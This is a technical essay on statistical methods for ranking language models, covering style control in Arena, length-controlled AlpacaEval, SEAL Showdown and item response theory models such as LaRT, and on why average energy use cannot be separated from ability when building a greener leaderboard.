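Suppose a model wins 60% of the time against a rival when its answer is much longer, but only 50% when the two answers are equally long. The best fit has a positive length coefficient γ and no gap in ability, so the style-controlled ranking rates the two models equally. This ranking estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

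Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, so one unit of the rescaled length difference raises an even chance of winning to 56%. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were all between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists. A style coefficient therefore depends on which other features the formula includes.

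The adjustment moved some models a long way in the overall ranking:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Five models shared sixth place before the adjustment, so a modest change in score could move one of them down several places. The pattern was similar on harder prompts, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th.

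These results don't prove that voters were mistaken about GPT-4o mini. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that something else, such as explaining the reasoning step by step, could make an answer both longer and better. If voters prefer such answers because the explanation is useful, style control discounts some of the model's quality along with its padding. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials to measure the effect of length directly.

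Analysts can extend the method to almost any feature they can count. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which a language model classified on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With all the features in the formula, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

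### Arena's current practice

Arena, formerly LMArena, publishes rankings both with and without style control for four of its ten categories of contest: text, vision, search and documents. Readers can see how much the adjustment changes each model's position. According to its *FAQ*, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model partly because such features are easy to add.

LMArena (2025) found that the style coefficients for text were fairly stable over time, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that style affected votes differently when models searched the web. In August 2025 the company made the unadjusted ranking the default for search while it studied the difference.

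In May 2026 Arena added two features unrelated to style. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into contests partway through, and noticed that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left. Models also did better if the earlier replies in the chat came from a model made by the same company. LMArena had seen a similar effect in 2025, when Google's Gemini models performed better after replies from other Gemini models.

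Position on the screen is a clearer confounder than length, because it has nothing to do with what an answer contains.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval replaces the human voters with a language model. Each model answers the same 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one from a fixed baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. A model's score is its win rate against the baseline.

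This score was easy to manipulate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024) asked the baseline model to answer the instructions again, either concisely or in as much detail as possible. The concise answers beat the model's standard answers 22.9% of the time, while the detailed answers beat them 64.3% of the time.

To correct for this, they fitted a formula in which the log-odds of winning are the sum of three terms:

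- the difference in ability between the model and the baseline
- the difference in length between the two answers, on a scale that flattens out so that extreme differences count for little more than large ones
- the difficulty of the instruction, because the baseline does better on some instructions than others

With the length term set to zero, the baseline's recalculated win rate was 41.9% with concise answers and 51.6% with detailed ones. The remaining difference may not all be bias, since a very short answer can leave out something useful.

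Models with short answers gained the most. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. Claude 3 Opus went from 29.0% to 40.4% and rose five places.

The adjustment also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. This is encouraging, but the comparison covered 38 models and the improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance. The Arena votes also reflected people's taste for length, so a closer match does not show that the adjusted score measures quality alone.

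Adjusting for length created a new way to cheat. A developer could deliberately cut answers short whenever the model was doing badly. The formula would then attribute those losses to length, and setting the length term to zero would remove them from the model's score. Dubois and colleagues made this harder by adding a weak penalty for large length coefficients, so that the formula attributes poor results to the model first.

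Most of the formula is fitted separately for each model, so adding a new model does not change the scores of the others. With HELM's mean win rate or the residuals from a fitted line, a new model can change the other scores.

### Loading time in SEAL Showdown

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, adjusts its SEAL Showdown rankings for something closer to energy use. People chat with a model of their choice, and the site occasionally asks them to compare its next answer with one from a second model, hiding both models' names until they vote. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a formula with three style features: the differences in token count, formatting and loading time.

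Voters strongly favoured long answers. A model won 20% of contests when its answer was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival's, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. More surprisingly, voters also favoured slow answers. Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but warns that the formula might leave out some other cause.

The table shows how each adjustment changed the ranks of some of the models:

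| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Claude Opus 4.1 was ranked both with and without extended reasoning. The two versions tied for second place before any adjustment, but adjusting for loading time alone put the reasoning version three places below the other. Reasoning helped on difficult prompts, but these were too rare on the site to affect the ranking much.

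Loading time is partly a confounder and partly a mediator. People may wait because the server is slow, which doesn't improve the answer, or because the model reasons for longer, which may. The formula uses one coefficient for both, so it can remove credit that the reasoning version earned through better answers. Scale AI could separate the two by adding random delays to some finished answers. Because the text would stay the same, any change in the votes would be due to the wait.

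Style control removes a feature's effect on the votes, whether that effect helped or hurt a model. It does not penalize models for the resources they use. Slow models lost places because voters liked slow answers, and the formula removed that advantage. If voters had disliked waiting, the same procedure would have moved slow models up.

### Why average energy cannot be separated from ability

Suppose an analyst wants to add energy to the formula as style control adds length. Let xi be model i's average energy use, counted in doublings as log2(energy in Wh). The log-odds that model i beats model j are then:

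(θi − θj) + γ(xi − xj)

Now choose any number c, replace every ability θi with θi − c·xi, and replace γ with γ + c. The log-odds become:

(θi − c·xi) − (θj − c·xj) + (γ + c)(xi − xj)

Multiplying out the brackets gives −c(xi − xj) from the abilities and +c(xi − xj) from the new coefficient, which cancel to leave the original expression. The win probabilities are therefore the same for every value of c, so no set of votes can provide evidence for one value over another.

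The choice of c nevertheless changes the ranking. The table starts with the invented models' original abilities and γ = 0, then applies two other values of c:

| Model | log2(energy) | Ability, c = 0 | Ability, c = 0.2 | Ability, c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| C | 1.32 | 0.20 | −0.06 | −0.33 |
| D | −1.32 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.53 |

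A ranks first in the first ability column, B in the second and D in the third, but all three versions predict that A wins 57% of its contests with B. When c is 0.2, for example, A's ability is 0.1 logits below B's, but the energy term adds 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4 logits in A's favor, which restores its 0.3-logit lead.

More votes would not help, because they only measure the gaps between the models more precisely. Adding more models would not help either, because each one adds one gap to the data and one unknown ability to the formula, so the formula always has one more unknown than the data can determine.

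Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, use the term "symmetries" for changes that leave the fit unchanged. The simplest is adding the same constant to every ability score. If the formula also estimates how much each model's performance varies, analysts can rescale all the scores and variations together. Neither change affects the order of the models, so analysts can choose any convenient convention. The energy symmetry is more serious because the choice of convention determines which model ranks first.

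Software can hide the problem by returning a single answer anyway. Arena describes an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, for systems with several parts such as a language model and its tools, that penalizes large coefficients, partly to ensure a single solution. If an analyst added energy to such a formula with a very weak penalty on the squared coefficients, the solution would be, of the versions that fit the votes equally well, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

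For the four invented models, that version has an energy coefficient of 0.197 and puts B ahead of A by 0.09 logits. But if the analyst counts energy in tenfold increases instead of doublings, the penalty selects a different version, in which A leads B by 0.10 logits. The votes and energy figures are the same in both cases, so which model leads depends on the base of the logarithm.

### Using the energy of each response

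The obstacle disappears if energy varies between answers from the same model, as length does. Suppose B uses 2 Wh for every answer, while A uses 4 Wh for half of its answers and 12 Wh for the rest, which still averages 8 Wh. A beats B 54% of the time with its cheaper answers and 60% with its expensive ones. In log-odds, its lead is 0.160 in the first case and 0.405 in the second. Going from 4 to 12 Wh is 1.58 doublings, so:

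γ = (0.405 − 0.160) / 1.58 = 0.155 per doubling

A's cheaper answers use twice as much energy as B's. Subtracting 0.155 for this doubling from the lead of 0.160 leaves 0.005, so the adjusted ranking puts A and B almost level.

The votes now determine γ, but γ does not measure voters' concern for energy, because these voters never saw how much energy the answers used. They may have liked A's high-energy answers because those answers were longer, or because the extra reasoning made them more accurate. A might also use more energy on difficult prompts, where it has a larger advantage over B regardless of how much energy it uses. To learn how much voters care about energy use, an evaluator has to show them the energy figures.

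Most energy figures would not provide even this much information. Outsiders often estimate the energy of an answer by multiplying its number of tokens by a fixed amount of energy per token for that model. In logarithms:

log2(energy) = log2(tokens) + log2(energy per token)

The last term is one fixed number per model, so the analyst cannot use the votes to separate its effect from ability. All the information about γ comes from the number of tokens. The analyst has measured how voters respond to longer output and then applied that response to hardware differences the voters could not see.

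For example, suppose two models write identical answers and split their votes evenly, but one runs on servers that use twice as much energy per token. With γ at 0.155, the adjusted ranking puts that model 0.155 logits below the other, as if it would lose 54% of their contests if both used the same energy. If voters preferred short answers, γ would be negative and the less efficient model would rank higher.

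### Constraints that produce a single answer

Statisticians can also add assumptions that make the energy coefficient identifiable. In covariate-assisted ranking, each competitor's total score is the sum of a part that its recorded properties explain and an "intrinsic" part that they do not. In *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, Fan, Hou and Yu (2022) note that this formula has too many unknowns, so they require the intrinsic scores to sum to zero and to be uncorrelated with the recorded properties.

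For the four invented models, these conditions give the same result as fitting a straight line to ability as a function of energy. The energy coefficient is the line's slope, and the intrinsic scores are the residuals. These scores rank B above A, even though A wins most of their contests.

The conditions amount to assuming that any ability that rises or falls in line with energy use is due to energy. If model A is better because its developer trained it well, and it also uses a lot of energy, the formula attributes some of the benefit of that training to energy. The votes cannot disprove the assumption, because it leaves every predicted win rate unchanged.

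The method works when the analyst wants the total score. The intrinsic and explained parts always add up to the ability that the votes support, so the total scores still rank the models A, B, C, D. A problem arises only if the analyst discards the explained part and calls the rest ability. Fan and colleagues tested the method on Pokémon battles and on choosing stocks, where recorded properties can help predict results.

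Fan, Hou and Yu (2024), in *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores*, replace these conditions with a different one. They assume that the recorded properties fully explain most competitors' scores, so that only k of the n competitors have an intrinsic score other than zero. With d recorded properties, the solution is unique if:

2k + d + 1 ≤ n

With energy as the only property and four models, k can be at most 1, so at least three of the four abilities would have to lie on a straight line when plotted against energy, and no three of them do. On a leaderboard of 50 models, k could be as high as 24, but the abilities of the other 26 would still have to lie exactly on such a line.

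This assumption seems implausible for language models, whose abilities also depend on things like training data, but it has the advantage that votes can contradict it. Fan and colleagues also provide a test of the extreme case, in which the recorded properties explain every competitor's score. The two papers use the same formula but could produce different intrinsic rankings from the same votes, so anyone who publishes such a ranking should state which constraint it uses.

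### Rankings that depend on the prompt

Properties of the prompt don't have this problem. Each model answers many kinds of prompts, so an analyst can estimate how its performance differs between them.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) gives each model a starting score and its own slope for each recorded property of the prompt. Adding the same amount to every model's starting score, or to every model's slope for a given property, shifts all the models' scores equally on any given prompt, so the win probabilities and the ranking stay the same. The paper therefore makes the starting scores sum to zero across models, and does the same with the slopes for each property.

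Suppose A's lead over B is:

−0.1 + 0.2 × log2(prompt tokens / 100)

For a 100-token prompt, B leads by 0.1 logits and wins 52% of the contests. For a 1,600-token prompt, which is four doublings longer, A leads by 0.7 and wins 67%. An overall ranking with A in first place would not show that someone who mostly asks short questions could use B and save 6 Wh per response without any loss of quality.

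Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied the method to five models, using about 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. The estimated order changed several times as prompts became longer. For long prompts, however, the votes often gave too little evidence to show which of several models was better. Such estimates tend to be less certain far from the typical prompt, because a small error in a slope has a larger effect there.

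### How certain a rank is

The way analysts calculate uncertainty can also make a ranking look more precise than it is. Arena gives each model a single rank and a "rank spread", the range of positions the model might really hold, based on comparing the confidence intervals of the models' scores. If two intervals overlap, either model could be ahead.

Treating two models as tied whenever their intervals overlap can miss real differences. Suppose A's ability is estimated at 1.0 and B's at 0.7, each with a margin of error of 0.2. A's interval, 0.8 to 1.2, overlaps B's, 0.5 to 0.9. Within these margins, though, B can be ahead only if A's estimate is too high and B's is too low. If the errors are independent, the margin of error for the difference is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. The estimated difference is 0.3, slightly more than that margin, so A can be ranked ahead.

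Avelar Menendez and colleagues therefore calculate intervals for the differences between models and use them to find the possible ranks. The intervals must also account for the number of comparisons, because an analyst who checks many pairs will eventually find a gap that is due to chance. Four models make six pairs, and a simple correction widens the margin from 0.28 to about 0.38. The 0.3-logit gap is no longer enough to put A first.

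Someone choosing only between A and B therefore has just enough evidence to prefer A, but someone who wants a reliable order for all four models does not. An evaluator ranking all four can report A and B as tied on ability and list their energy use, 8 Wh and 2 Wh, in a separate column.

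## Adjusting rankings built from benchmark answers

When language models answer a fixed set of questions instead of competing for votes, analysts usually estimate their ability with item response theory (IRT). Analysts can include energy use in an IRT model in two ways. In latent regression, it adjusts the ability they expect a language model to have before they mark any answers. In a MIMIC ("multiple indicators, multiple causes") model, it can also change the chance of answering particular questions correctly.

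### What each method assumes

IRT analysts often assume that abilities follow a bell curve. In latent regression, as Chen and colleagues describe it, the centre of that curve depends on a covariate. With energy as the covariate:

ability of model i = α + β × log2(energy) + a random departure with standard deviation σ

Latent regression doesn't change the Rasch formula for the probability that a model answers a question correctly. It therefore assumes that energy use helps to predict ability, but that two equally able models are equally likely to answer any given question correctly, however much energy they use.

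A MIMIC model drops that last assumption for some of the questions. In a simple version based on the Rasch formula, with x for the covariate:

P(model i answers q correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − bq + γq·xi)))

Educational testers use such models to find questions that work differently for different groups. For example, a reading passage may cover a topic that girls know more about than boys, so it tests knowledge of the topic as well as reading.

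Suppose a benchmark's software cuts off every answer after 4,000 tokens, and this affects only five of its 50 questions. The variable x is 1 for models that reason at length and 0 for the rest. If γ is −1.5 for an affected question, a long reasoner whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an 18% chance of getting it right, compared with 50% for an equally able model with short reasoning. Because γ accounts for the effect of the cut-off, this difference does not lower the long reasoner's ability score.

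The 45 unaffected questions make it possible to separate γ from ability. If γ could take any value on every question, the analyst could add 1 logit to every γ, subtract 1 logit from the ability of every long reasoner and get the same predictions. The same problem prevents analysts from using votes to separate average energy use from ability. A MIMIC model needs some questions that the covariate does not affect, and analysts usually have to identify them from the data.

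Test procedures can cause similar problems. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combined results on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from HELM and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They found that abilities shifted systematically between the two procedures. A procedure that makes every question harder affects scores in the same way as lower ability, so an analyst needs models tested under both procedures to separate the two effects.

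### How latent regression separates equal scores

Suppose two models take the same short test and both score 0.5 logits, with a standard error of 0.4. One uses 8 Wh per response and the other uses 0.4 Wh. The line fitted to the four invented models predicts abilities of 0.91 and −0.03 at those energy levels. If the abilities of real models typically differ from the line by 0.3 logits, latent regression gives the test result this weight:

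0.3² / (0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36

The other 0.64 goes to the line's prediction, so the estimates become:

- 8 Wh model: 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.91 = 0.76
- 0.4 Wh model: 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.64 × (−0.03) = 0.16

The models did equally well, but the method puts their abilities 0.60 logits apart. On a question of difficulty 0.5, each model would have a 50% chance of answering correctly based on the test results alone, compared with 57% and 42% based on the adjusted abilities.

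Latent regression favours models that use more electricity. It pulls each ability estimate towards the line, so a model scores higher if other models with similar energy use are able. Ranking by residuals penalises high energy use, because it subtracts the line's prediction from ability. With these figures, a developer using latent regression could raise a model's score by 0.64 × 0.217, or 0.14 logits, by doubling its energy use without improving any of its answers.

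Longer tests reduce the effect. Under the Rasch model, a question is most informative when the language model has an even chance of answering it correctly, and 25 such questions give an ability estimate with a standard error of 0.4. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard error.

| Questions | Standard error | Weight on the test | 8 Wh model | 0.4 Wh model | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
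| 25 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 2,500 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

The distortion would hardly matter on a test with thousands of questions, but CoworkerBench has only 100 tasks, and some competition mathematics tests have 30 questions. Most questions are also less informative than this because they are too easy or too hard for a given model, so real tests need more of them to reach the same precision.

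### When this kind of borrowing is legitimate

The adjusted estimates have some justification. Von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy, in *What are plausible values and why are they useful?*, explain this with basketball free throws. Players average a 50% success rate at School A and 70% at School B, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points within each school. If a player from each school makes 6 throws out of 10, the best estimates of their long-run success rates are 53% and 67%. After 60 out of 100, the estimates are 58% and 62%, and after 300 out of 500, they are 59.5% and 60.4%.

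In the article's simulated tryouts, players who made 6 out of 10 had true success rates averaging 52.4% at School A and 66.5% at School B. A coach choosing a whole team would therefore benefit from considering each player's school, but a talented player from School A could reasonably object to being marked down for their school.

The same is true of the two language models. If the line and the spread around it are right, combining them with the test result reduces the typical error from 0.4 to 0.24 logits. This helps when the aim is to be right on average across many models. But a ranking compares individual models, and readers expect a model's position to depend on its own answers.

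Borrowing is more clearly useful for describing groups. Von Davier and colleagues simulated 4,000 students who each answered eight questions, drawn from two social groups with true average abilities of 0.69 and −0.71. Estimates that ignored group membership gave averages of 0.56 and −0.55, understating the gap by about a fifth. Estimates that included group membership gave 0.69 and −0.68.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of what American pupils know, uses latent regression for this purpose. NCES's *Estimation of Population and Student Group Distributions* explains that NAEP gives each pupil too few questions for a reliable individual score. NAEP estimates the questions' difficulties without using background information. For each pupil, it then draws twenty random values from the range of abilities that fit the pupil's answers and background, according to NCES's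 *Using Population-Structure Model Parameters to Create Plausible Values*. Researchers use these values to calculate averages and spreads for groups, but the values are not suitable as scores for individual pupils.

An analyst could similarly use latent regression to check whether models that use more than 4 Wh per response are more able on average than those that use less than 1 Wh. It can also help predict the ability of an untested model. At 2 Wh, the invented models' line gives a predicted ability of 0.475 logits, give or take 0.3. An evaluator with a limited budget might use such predictions to decide what to test first. Once the evaluator has tested a model, its rank should depend only on its answers.

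Analysts can also study a covariate after estimating ability. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) extracted three broad abilities from HELM scores for 29 models on 27 tasks, then correlated each ability with the logarithm of model size. The correlations were 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for predicting text. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 29 models, many from the same few developers. The interval for reasoning, for example, runs from 0.19 to 0.73. But because size was used only after the abilities had been estimated, it could not alter any model's ability score. The same procedure would work for energy.

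### The Latency-Response Theory model

Latency-Response Theory (LaRT), which Xu and colleagues introduced in December 2025, predicts both whether a language model will answer correctly and how many reasoning tokens it will write. Its design comes from a 2007 statistical model by van der Linden that gives each person taking a computerised test both an ability and a speed.

In LaRT, each language model likewise has an ability θ and a speed τ (tau):

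P(model i answers q correctly) = Φ(aq·θi + bq)

log(reasoning tokens) = ωq − φq·τi + random variation

Φ turns any number into a probability using the normal curve, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. For each question, a describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and b describes how easy it is. The typical length of its answers, on a logarithmic scale, is ω, and φ describes how much that length depends on a model's speed. If φ is 0.7, a model one unit slower than average writes about twice as many tokens as an average one.

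"Speed" here means how few tokens a model writes. A model that writes the same number of tokens on a slow server and a fast one has the same speed on both.

Length does not appear in the formula for correct answers. Only ρ (rho), the correlation between ability and speed across models, connects the two parts. Both traits are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

ρ is identifiable, unlike the effect of average energy in a Bradley–Terry model. Each model has many right or wrong answers and many reasoning lengths, so analysts can see how the two vary together across models. Xu and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if at least three questions distinguish between abilities and at least three distinguish between speeds. Uniqueness also requires a convention that higher ability means more correct answers and higher speed means shorter reasoning.

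No simple formula gives the best-fitting values, so the researchers use a repeated procedure:

1. Calculate rough starting values from the tables of answers and lengths.
2. Using the current values for the questions and ρ, draw a random but plausible ability and speed for each model.
3. Average the evidence from these draws with the evidence from earlier rounds, giving each new round less influence so that the random variation settles down.
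4. Choose new values for the questions and ρ that best fit this average, and return to step 2 until they stop changing much.
5. Fix those values and find the most probable ability and speed for each model.

### The data behind LaRT

The study used four mathematics tests: MATH500 (500 questions), AMC23 (40), and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions (30 each). The researchers tested open models both with and without a worked example in the prompt. They treated the two versions of each model as separate test takers and had 138 test takers after removing those with no correct answers. The method assumes that test takers are independent, which is doubtful for two versions of one model or for several models from one family. Xu and colleagues suggest that a later version of the method could account for families.

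In LaRT, ability and speed had a strong negative correlation, meaning that more able models tended to reason for longer. The correlation was strongest on the hardest questions.

The reasoning lengths are not fully comparable because the researchers counted tokens with each model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If one tokenizer splits the same text into more tokens than another, its model will seem to have reasoned for longer.

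Reasoning was also cut off at 10,240 tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B averaged 8,333 tokens on AIME 2025, so it probably reached the limit on many questions. Some of its mistakes may therefore be due more to the cut-off than to its ability.

LaRT's estimate of ability, like any other, describes a model as it ran in the test. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* makes this point about people, who would have scored higher and worked more slowly if they had focused more on accuracy. Raising a language model's effort setting can likewise raise its score and slow it down.

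### How much LaRT improves on ordinary IRT

Xu and colleagues compared the two methods in several ways, and a lower figure is better in every row:

| Comparison | Ordinary IRT | LaRT |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicting unseen answers | 0.269 | 0.183 |
| Variance of ability estimates across five sets of questions, added up over all models | 2.34 | 2.01 |
| Error in the questions' a values, using 50 models | 28.8 | 3.9 |
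| Error in the questions' a values, using 75 models | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Error in the questions' a values, using 125 models | 0.63 | 0.58 |

To test prediction, the researchers combined the three smaller tests into a set of 100 questions. They calibrated the questions on 100 models, then used each remaining model's answers to 80 of the questions to predict its answers to the other 20. LaRT reduced the average error by about a third.

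However, this measure can reward overconfidence. If a model has a 70% chance of answering correctly, predicting 70% gives an average error of 0.42, while predicting 100% gives only 0.30. Some of LaRT's advantage might therefore come from more extreme predictions. A score that is best on average when the prediction matches the true probability, such as the average squared error, would show whether it does.

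For the second row, the researchers split MATH500 into five sets of 100 questions and estimated every model's ability separately on each. LaRT's estimates varied 14% less. But a model that writes long answers on one set will probably write long answers on the others, so using length makes the estimates more consistent whether or not it makes them more accurate.

The gain with 50 models is large because ordinary IRT failed. If every stronger model answers a question correctly and every weaker one gets it wrong, the best-fitting value of a is infinite. The extra information from the lengths let LaRT avoid this. With 75 models, ordinary IRT did slightly better, and with more than 75, the two methods performed similarly.

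Simulations give better evidence about accuracy because the researchers know the true abilities. With 50 questions and a correlation of −0.8 between ability and speed, LaRT estimated ability more accurately than ordinary IRT. It also ranked the simulated models more accurately when the data came from formulas different from its own. But in every simulation, ability and speed were correlated in the way LaRT assumes.

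Studies of people provide similar evidence. *Improving the Precision of Ability Estimates Using Time-On-Task Variables* applied van der Linden's model to the computer-based mathematics test in PISA 2012, an international survey of schoolchildren. Adding response times made the ability estimates more precise in all 31 countries studied, assuming the model described the data well.

### Why length sharpens the estimates

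If long reasoning usually goes with high ability, a model's lengths provide some information about its ability before anyone marks its answers. For a model whose speed is known precisely, Xu and colleagues' formula is:

information about ability = 1 / (1 − ρ²) + information from each answer, added up

The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of this total. Ordinary IRT ignores length, which is the same as setting ρ to 0, so the first term is 1. When ρ is −0.8, the first term is 2.78. The extra 1.78 adds as much to the total as about five well-matched questions would if *a* is 0.75, a typical value in the simulations.

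The bonus stays the same however long the test is. It reduces the standard error by 15% with ten well-matched questions, by 7% with 30, and by less than 1% with 500. In the researchers' simulations, LaRT's advantage also shrank as they increased the test from 20 questions to 200.

### Whether length also changes individual scores

Xu and colleagues write that length does not directly alter the "definition of ability", which is true of the formula for correct answers, but length does alter the estimates. Given a model's speed, τ, its expected ability under LaRT is ρ × τ, with a variance of 1 − ρ². This is latent regression with speed as the covariate, so it has the same effect on equal scores.

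Suppose two models give the same right and wrong answers, and those answers alone give an ability estimate of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.4, measured in standard deviations of ability across models. One model has a speed of −1 and writes long reasoning, while the other has a speed of +1 and writes briefly. If ρ is −0.8, LaRT predicts abilities of 0.8 and −0.8 from speed alone. It gives the estimate from the answers a weight of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69, so the final estimates are 0.45 for the slower model and −0.04 for the faster one. Ordinary IRT would give both models 0.26, because it pulls their estimates towards the same average.

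Something similar happened with real models on AIME 2025:

| Model | Correct answers out of 30 | Average reasoning tokens | Order under IRT | Order under LaRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 15 | 5,168 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 14 | 5,922 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14 | 8,333 | 3 | 3 |

In the ranking of these three models, the Instruct model overtook the Thinking model. It gave one fewer correct answer and used 15% more reasoning tokens. The two are versions of the same design, so the Instruct model probably used about 15% more electricity. Xu and colleagues attribute the change in order to its longer reasoning.

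LaRT considers which questions each model answered and how informative they were, as well as the length of its reasoning. It therefore does not always put the longest reasoning first, and Qwen3-32B stayed in third place. A difference of one question in 30 could easily be due to chance, so neither order is certain. Still, across the whole list, models with longer reasoning generally ranked higher under LaRT than under ordinary IRT.

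This makes LaRT a poor basis for a public ranking. A developer could raise a model's estimated ability by making it write more before giving the same answers. LaRT also assumes that length is related to ability in the same way for every model, but as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, some models reason at length on hard questions and still get them wrong. *Improving precision of ability estimation* describes a related problem with van der Linden's model of response times, which uses only a person's overall speed, although unusually slow or fast answers to particular questions may also be related to ability.

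Xu and colleagues suggest that a future version could include environmental impact as another covariate "to modify the rankings". If they added it in the same way as length, LaRT would treat high energy use as evidence of ability wherever the two rise together, as they do among the invented models. That would move wasteful models up, which would probably surprise anyone who wanted a greener ranking. LaRT would also count much of the same evidence twice, because energy use depends heavily on the number of tokens.

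An evaluator can keep LaRT's benefits without this distortion by using it to estimate the questions' properties. The evaluator would then fix those values, calculate each model's ability from its right and wrong answers alone, and list the model's speed in a separate column.

### Choosing better questions instead

Adaptive testing makes a short test more precise without using a covariate, by giving each language model the questions that are most informative about its ability. In the Rasch model, the information from a question is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. A question with a 50% chance provides 0.25 units and one with a 90% chance provides 0.09, so 25 well-matched questions provide as much information as about 70 easy ones.

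To match questions to models, the evaluator needs to know how difficult the questions are. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues used the answers of 183 models to estimate the difficulty of more than 78,000 questions from 22 datasets in HELM. They published these estimates and added adaptive testing to HELM's software. When they compared one correct and one incorrect answer from held-out data, their Rasch model had assigned the correct one a higher probability of being correct 83% of the time on average.

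Truong and colleagues tried adaptive testing on Llama 3.1 8B with a set of questions about toxic comments. They had left this model out when estimating the questions' difficulties. Over the first 200 questions, adaptive testing gave an ability estimate much closer to the full-set result than random selection did. This result covers only one model and one dataset, so the number of questions saved may differ elsewhere.

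The published difficulties are based on HELM's prompts and scoring, and Takayama and Shimizu's results suggest that a different procedure could change the ability estimates. If nearly all the questions are easy for the newest models, the software will have few that match their ability. Because HELM is in maintenance mode, evaluators may have to add harder questions and estimate their difficulties themselves.

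Adaptive testing gives more able models harder questions, which often need longer reasoning, so their average energy per response rises partly because of the test. Suppose model A writes 8,000 tokens per question, the same as a typical model would on those questions, while model B writes 3,000 on questions where a typical model writes 2,000. A uses more than twice as many tokens per question as B, but B is wordier compared with a typical model on the same questions.

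LaRT's second formula can correct for this, because it estimates each question's typical response length separately from each model's speed. The evaluator could use it to predict how many tokens each model would write on the same questions, then multiply by the model's measured energy per token. The evaluator could check the predictions by running every model on a small shared set of questions.

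## Combining ability and cost in one score

An evaluator who wants one order that includes energy can take the estimated abilities and subtract a charge:

score = ability − λ × log2(energy in Wh)

Here λ (lambda) is the amount of ability a user would give up to halve the energy use. A user with a λ of 0.15 would accept a model that loses 54% of its contests with a rival but uses half as much electricity. With a λ of 0.30, the user would accept a model that loses 57%.

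λ is a judgement of value. Blind votes cannot reveal it, because the win rates are the same whatever λ a user has in mind. What an evaluator can publish is the values at which the order changes. Two models tie when λ equals the gap in ability divided by the gap in doublings of energy, which for A and B is 0.3 / 2, or 0.15. For all four invented models:

| λ (logits per doubling) | Order |
|---|---|
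| below 0.08 | A, B, C, D |
| 0.08 to 0.15 | A, B, D, C |
| 0.15 to 0.23 | B, A, D, C |
| 0.23 to 0.30 | B, D, A, C |
| 0.30 to 0.48 | D, B, A, C |
| above 0.48 | D, B, C, A |

Readers can use this table even if they know their λ only roughly. B is the best choice for any λ between 0.15 and 0.30, and C is never the best choice because B beats it on both measures.

The thresholds are only as certain as the measurements. If the 0.3-logit gap between A and B has a margin of error of 0.28, the first change of leader could come anywhere from 0.01 to 0.29. If A uses twice as much energy as estimated, the change comes at 0.10 instead of 0.15.

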